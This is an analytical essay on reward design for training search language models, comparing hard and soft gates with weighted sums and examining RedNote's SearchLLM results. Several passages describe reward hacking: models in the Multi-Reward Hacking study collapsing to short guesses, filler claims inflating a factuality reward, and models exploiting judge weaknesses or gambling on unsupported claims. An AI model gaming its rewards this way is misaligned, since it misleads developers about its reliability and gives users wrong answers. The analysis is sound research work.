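With a weighted sum or a limit on an average, enough usefulness can make up for an unsupported claim in any single answer. A gate is meant to prevent this. It lets the score on one criterion decide whether, or how much, the other scores count. If $s$ is an answer's support score and $U$ its usefulness, a hard gate switches at a threshold $t$ and a soft gate scales:

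$$R_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } s \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{soft}} = s \times U$$

The two can disagree. Here again are the invented answers about visiting the Bob Marley Museum, one with four supported claims and one that adds an unsupported claim about free parking.

| Answer | Support | Usefulness | Hard gate, $t = 1$ | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
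| Four supported claims | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus free parking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

The hard gate rejects the parking claim, but the soft gate gives the answer a higher score for including it. A soft gate still penalizes unsupported claims, but only in proportion to the support lost. Losing a fifth of the support score still raises the overall score if usefulness rises by more than a quarter, and the parking claim raises it by 60%. A weighted sum with three quarters of the weight on support rejected the same claim, so a soft gate isn't always stricter than a sum. If the gating score can only be 0 or 1, multiplying by it is the same as switching the other scores on or off, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out.

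A gate applies to each answer, whereas a constraint usually applies to an average. Under a 5% limit on unsupported claims, a model can get one drug dose completely wrong and stay within the limit. With a hard gate, an answer with the wrong dose gets no reward whenever the question comes up in training, though it may come up too rarely for the model to learn much. But a gate has no target rate, so a company can't use it to set a 5% limit.

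### Earlier gates

Threshold rules are older than GRPO. In 2023, Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. An answer's reward was its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes something closer to a soft gate. For prompts that raise safety issues, one score from 0 to 1 measures how well the answer follows the content policy, and another measures how helpful it is. A truly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful one gets little. When a direct answer would be unsafe, the model can get a high reward only by offering a safe alternative.

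Developers of search agents mostly use gates to enforce format. In *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the reward is the answer's word overlap with the reference answer, multiplied by a format score of 0 or 1. GRACE's staged reward is a longer chain of such gates. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) applies gates to software agents, which earn nothing for their intermediate steps if they finish without producing a patch.

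A gate can also combine two desirable properties. Search-G1's bonus for searching requires both a need to search and reliance on the evidence. Cheng and colleagues also add a hard gate, so only correct answers can receive the bonus.

### RedNote's two layers

RedNote's SearchLLM, which Wu and colleagues described in March 2026, has the most detailed gate for generative search. They sort 20 criteria into two layers.

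| Layer | Group | What the criteria ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom line | Hallucination | A first sentence free of obvious hallucination; no hallucinated claims; agreement with general knowledge; refusal when there is no evidence |
| Bottom line | Basic quality | No self-contradiction; no gibberish; no strong repetition or contradiction between turns |
| Bottom line | Format | A well-formed layout; an acceptable length |
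| Behavioural | Query | An answer to the question the user asked; good planning |
| Behavioural | Evidence | Sources that help, don't strongly conflict, aren't irrelevant, cover the user's needs and differ from each other |
| Behavioural | Richness | Varied claims |
| Behavioural | Usability | Little off-topic text; the main answer first; little repetition |

Every score lies between 0 and 1. The bottom-line scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ enter a smoothed geometric mean, and the behavioural scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$ enter an ordinary weighted mean, with weights $w_j$ that experts chose. The reward is the product of the two means:

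$$B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad U = \frac{\sum_j w_j u_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad R = B\,U$$

with $\delta = 0.01$. The different means reflect what each layer is for. In the weighted mean, a good score on one criterion offsets a bad score on another, which is fine for brevity and breadth. A geometric mean multiplies the scores before taking the root, so one score near zero pulls down the whole result.

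Wu and colleagues give two reasons for adding $\delta$. First, they compute $B$ from logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Second, without $\delta$, the gate is extremely sensitive near zero. Suppose eight criteria score 1 and a judge wavers between 0.0001 and 0.01 on the ninth, a meaningless difference. This would move the unsmoothed mean from 0.36 to 0.60, but the smoothed mean only from 0.60 to 0.65.

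Smoothing also matters for GRPO. Without it, an answer that scores zero on any bottom-line criterion earns zero reward. On a hard query, all 16 answers in a group might fail at least one of these criteria, and the model would then learn nothing from that group. With smoothing, an answer that fails one criterion earns more than an otherwise equal answer that fails two, so the model can improve gradually.

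### Does usefulness ever compromise reliability?

Wu and colleagues conclude that with their gate, "the pursuit of user utility never compromises the foundational reliability" of the search system. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The bottom-line criteria cover what makes an answer reliable.
2. The judges score these criteria correctly.
3. An answer that fails any of them earns less than every answer that passes them all, however useful it is.
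4. Training on these rewards therefore moves the model towards reliable answers.

Premise 3 is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that all nine listed criteria enter the gate separately and that an answer scores 0 on one and 1 on the rest. Its bottom-line factor is

$$B = \left(\frac{0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/9} = 0.0099^{1/9} \approx 0.60$$

| Criteria failed completely | Share of the reward that remains |
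|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 21% |
| All 9 | 1% |

A sound but dull answer with a usefulness of 0.5 scores 0.50. A livelier answer with an invented claim and a usefulness of 0.9 scores higher, at $0.60 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, so premise 3 is false.

The ninth root softens the penalty for a single failure, which would otherwise leave only 1% of the reward. Lowering $\delta$ is a poor substitute for removing the root, since with the root in place $\delta$ would have to be about one billionth for a single failure to leave 10%.

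This matters less when sound answers are more useful, because a failed answer can score at most 0.60 and so can never beat a sound answer with a usefulness above that. RedNote's fine-tuned baseline averaged about 0.80 over the four behavioural groups, weighted equally, so the gate probably ranks most answers to ordinary queries as intended.

The danger is greater when the documents don't contain the answer. The right response is then to say so, which is bound to score low on usefulness. If that response has a usefulness of 0.3, the invented answer in the example easily outscores it. But an invented answer would score only 0.19, and lose, if it failed three criteria at once by hallucinating in its first sentence, hallucinating in its claims and not refusing. Whether the gate makes abstaining score higher than inventing an answer therefore depends on how many criteria penalize the same mistake.

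Partial failures reduce the reward even less. If a judge gave the answer with the parking claim 0.8 for hallucination, because four of its five claims are supported, the answer would keep 97.6% of its reward. Wu and colleagues describe their bottom-line criteria as binary or nearly so, and this small penalty is a good reason to keep them that way.

Still, the gate is much stricter than a simple weighted sum. With equal weights on all 20 criteria, one complete failure lowers the score by 0.05, which a rise of 0.09 in average usefulness offsets. Under the gate, an answer with a usefulness of 0.5 would have to reach about 0.84 to offset the same failure.

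Premise 1 is doubtful too, partly because none of the nine criteria deals with harmful content. The criteria may also miss outdated answers. Wu and colleagues classify the stale answer about "Skibidi" as a failure of robustness to evidence, which belongs to the behavioural layer. The criterion for agreement with general knowledge may catch some outdated claims, but a model's general knowledge is often out of date.

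Answering the wrong question is also a behavioural failure. One RedNote user asked which gate to enter for Baixi, a scenic area on Changbai Mountain, when coming from the Wanda Resort. The baseline recommended the entrance for the mountain's West Slope, which is a different place, and added advice about taxis, motion sickness and windbreakers. This recommendation could pass the hallucination checks if the cited document describes the West Slope entrance accurately. With equal weights on the 11 behavioural criteria, answering the wrong question lowers usefulness by at most 0.09, while an answer of unacceptable length loses 40% of its reward.

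Premise 4 fails when every answer in a group breaks the same rule. Suppose four answers all contain an invented claim and have usefulness scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The smoothed gate multiplies all four scores by 0.60, but GRPO cancels the common factor. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as if all four answers had been sound. Smoothing lets the model learn from a bad group, but here that means strongly reinforcing the most useful answer despite its invented claim. A hard gate would give all four zero and leave the model unchanged.

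Even a hard gate with a perfect judge can reward gambling, because the model doesn't know for certain which of its claims will pass. A cautious answer with a usefulness of 0.5 and a 99% chance of passing scores 0.495 on average. A bolder answer with a usefulness of 0.8 averages 0.56, despite having only a 70% chance of passing.

### What a stricter gate would cost

Closing the gate completely on any failure makes premise 2 much more important. Suppose nine judges are each right 92% of the time, roughly the accuracy of RedNote's judge for hallucinated claims, and make their mistakes independently. A flawless answer would then pass all nine with probability $0.92^9 \approx 47\%$, so more than half of all flawless answers would receive no reward.

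RedNote's real figures are close to this. Wu and colleagues report accuracies for six of the bottom-line judges, ranging from 78.2% for self-contradiction to 94.2% for repetition and contradiction between turns. If these accuracies apply equally to good and bad answers, a flawless answer passes all nine checks about 44% of the time, even if the other three never make a mistake.

The 47% looks less damaging when compared with the figure for flawed answers. The table shows both gates under the same assumptions, for equally useful answers.

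| | Hard gate | RedNote's soft gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of reward kept by a flawless answer | 47% | 75% |
| Average share kept by an answer with one real failure | 4% | 49% |
| Difference, in standard deviations of the reward | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The hard gate is noisier but separates the two kinds of answer by a wider margin, and these effects nearly cancel. Judging errors alone are therefore a weak argument for the soft gate. Its main advantage is that the model can learn more from it, because a hard gate discards the usefulness scores of more than half the flawless answers and gives no signal when every answer in a group fails a check.

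Soft gates have some experimental support. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compares ways of shortening a model's answers when a reward model scores quality on a continuous scale. Multiplying the quality score by a length factor shortened the answers while keeping quality level with ordinary GRPO. Applying the length penalty only above a quality threshold gave lower quality and overly short answers at every threshold tested. The multiplied version is the paper's own method, and the experiment scored general quality rather than factual support.

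A gate can be stricter for some criteria than for others. A program can reliably check whether a link appears among the retrieved documents, so failing that check could reduce the other scores to zero, while failing a check that depends on a language model's judgment could reduce them only partly.

### What RedNote's training runs found

Wu and colleagues started several training runs from the same fine-tuned baseline. One used a weighted sum of their scores and another used the gate. The table shows the average score in each group on test queries.

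| Group | Fine-tuned baseline | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (bottom line) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality (bottom line) | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format (bottom line) | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Query (behavioural) | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Evidence (behavioural) | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness (behavioural) | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability (behavioural) | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

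The gate did better than the weighted sum on six of the seven groups and slightly worse on basic quality. On hallucination, the baseline fell 0.082 short of a perfect score, the weighted sum 0.029 and the gate 0.016. The weighted sum removed about two thirds of the baseline's shortfall, and the gate removed a further 15% or so.

Wu and colleagues write that the weighted sum suffered from the seesaw effect, improving behavioural scores at the expense of the bottom line. The final scores don't show this, because the weighted sum beat the baseline on every bottom-line group. The effect may have appeared during training, when they say the model occasionally gave up some bottom-line performance for small gains in usefulness. By their account, the gated model first reached high bottom-line scores and began to improve richness only once these had stabilised "above the threshold".

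The formula has no threshold, but fixing a bottom-line failure still raises the reward more than any other fix. Repairing one complete failure raises the reward by 67%. Raising one of 11 equally weighted behavioural criteria from 0 to 1 adds 0.09 to usefulness, a gain of about 13% for an answer that started at 0.7.

The two rewards differ most on evidence, which the gate doesn't protect, and this is hard to explain. Once all bottom-line scores reach 1, the weighted sum is a constant plus a multiple of $U$ and the gated reward is $U$, so GRPO computes identical advantages from them if the behavioural weights are the same. The gain on evidence must therefore come from groups in which bottom-line scores still varied, from different weights, or from chance. The comparison has no repeat runs to show how large chance differences are.

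The weighted sum may also have been a weak baseline. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when rewards are summed, GRPO favours the one that varies most within a group, even if the developer considers another more important. Tuning the weights or normalising each score separately might have closed part of the gap without a gate.

The scorer in these tests was the reward system used in training. Both the weighted sum and the gate trained on its judges, so neither had an obvious advantage, but a model that exploited a judge's weaknesses would still look better than one that didn't. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) shows how misleading a training reward can be, using FactGRPO, whose reward depends on the numbers of supported and total claims plus a term for relevance. The relevance term contributed so little that a true but irrelevant claim earned as much as a useful one, and adding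 more of these filler claims raised the reward. They appeared in about two fifths of the long responses from every method that answered at length. Of two other rewards in the study, one mostly rewarded giving a verdict in the expected form on open-ended questions, and the other rewarded short answers.

The experts' blind comparison of answers to 1,000 queries is therefore the best offline evidence for SearchLLM. They considered factual consistency, safety, richness, conciseness and logic, and preferred SearchLLM's answers significantly more often than those of representative baselines. This makes it unlikely that the higher scores were only an artefact of the judges. But the experts gave an overall preference, so a clearer, shorter answer could win without being better supported. The scores for query, evidence and usability also rose, so the experts may have preferred SearchLLM's answers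 for reasons other than factual support.

### The live test

RedNote then tested the gated model on its AI search service, which gets over 150 million page views a day. Each version in the test received 10% of the traffic over the same period. The share of sessions in which a user stayed on the answer for more than five seconds, which RedNote calls valid consumption, rose by 1.03%. Repeat searches, in which a user rewrites the query right after seeing the answer, fell by 2.81%. Both changes are relative (a share of 60% would become about 60.6%) and statistically significant. Fewer users scrolled past the answer within a second and a half. The model also did well in a few subject areas that Wu and colleagues had kept out of its training data.

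The comparison was with RedNote's fine-tuned production baseline, not with the model trained on a weighted sum. It shows that reinforcement learning with this set of scores improved the service, but not that the gate was responsible. The weighted-sum model also beat the baseline on every group of scores offline and might have done about as well with users.

Reading time is also a poor measure of truth, because a convincing false answer can keep someone reading for more than five seconds. A reader who believes the answer has no reason to search again, so repeat searches are better at detecting mistakes that people notice. Someone told in January 2026 to wait for a premiere in August 2025 will probably search again, but someone told to treat a fungal disease with antibiotics may not.

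The daily audit came closest to measuring reliability, and severe problems such as obvious hallucinations stayed minimal in it. That is reassuring about the launch, but it doesn't show that reliability improved, and "obvious" hallucinations exclude those that can be found only by checking the sources.

### Gates against sums outside search

The strongest independent evidence for gates comes from mathematics and programming tasks. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a main reward for correct answers and a second, easier reward. In one setting, the second reward went to answers shorter than 200 tokens, which is a reasonable goal. In the other, it went to negative final answers, to imitate a faulty grader.

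Their gated reward is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct one and 1 for a correct one that also earns the second reward. They compared it with sums, a Lagrangian constraint and the smaller of the two scores, which rewards an answer only if it satisfies both. The table shows the share of test problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B, short answers | Average length in tokens | Qwen3-4B, negative answers | Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers |
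|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Sum, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.0% |
| Both required | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% | 38.7% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 49.4% |

With an equal-weighted sum, the larger model stopped solving problems and wrote bare guesses of about nine tokens. A guess always earns the brevity reward, so it scores at least 1, while a full solution that is too long for that reward and correct 90% of the time would average 0.9. Li and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this situation, GRPO converges on the easy behaviour from any starting point, even if the model mostly tries to solve the problem at first.

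A weight of 0.1 on brevity failed to prevent this because GRPO normalises rewards within each group of attempts. Without normalisation, the weight should have been small enough, since a solution raises the expected reward whenever it has more than about an 11% chance of being right. But on a hard problem, all eight attempts in a group may be wrong. If four are short and four are long, their rewards are 0.1 and 0, and normalising turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. Brevity then counts as much as it would with a large weight, on the problems where the model most needs to keep trying. With the smaller model and the reward for negative answers, every weight that Li and colleagues tried, down to 0.1, only delayed the collapse.

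Their gate avoids this by giving every wrong answer exactly zero, so a group of wrong answers has no effect. RedNote's smoothed gate doesn't close completely, so a group in which every answer fails still produces a full-strength signal for usefulness. The gate's success in these experiments therefore can't simply be credited to RedNote's formula.

The results for "both required" suggest that developers should be careful about which criteria they include in the gate. That rule gives no reward for a correct but long solution, so a lucky short guess becomes the easiest way to get any reward. RedNote includes length in its bottom-line criteria. Its gate is much softer, and answers only need to be an acceptable length, not especially short, but if good answers often exceed the limit, the gate could still push the model towards thin ones.

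With the reward for short answers, the gate lowered accuracy by about five percentage points for the larger model and three for the smaller one, while making answers 44% and 33% shorter. In programming, where the second reward was for fast programs, the gate matched training on correctness alone (59.5% against 59.3% for the larger model), while the equal-weighted sum fell to 35.0%. The gated model's programs also ran slightly faster than those from correctness-only training, averaging 434 milliseconds against 486.

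The Lagrangian constraint probably failed because Li and colleagues combined the scores before GRPO normalised them. Girgis and colleagues, who had good results with constraints in driving and mathematics, also found that combining the scores first worked less well. The table is therefore evidence against this way of implementing a constraint rather than against constraints in general.

Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, also tried giving the reward for an easy goal only when the score on a harder one reached a threshold. They report that this improved results on the harder goal more than raising its weight did. With the gate in place, changing the weights also had more of the intended effect. A gate can therefore be combined with a weighted sum, using the gate to set the priority and the weights to make finer adjustments.

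In these experiments, a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, but in search a fallible judge has to decide whether documents support an answer. Since a gate makes every other reward depend on that judge, the model gains more reward by exploiting any weakness in it. Li and colleagues choose which reward to use as the gate by training the model on each one alone for 300 steps and picking the one that moves it least from its starting point, because they expect that exploiting a loophole requires unusual text. This method picked correctness every time, but they warn that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want. Training with a support judge that passes any claim containing an exact number might move the model very little.

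Among companies that run search products, only RedNote seems to have published a comparison of gated and summed rewards. Tencent's customer-service system sums its rewards in training, then filters the finished answers. Such a filter does at answer time what a hard gate does in training. It can stop a bad answer to a query that wasn't in the training data, but it doesn't teach the model to write a better one.
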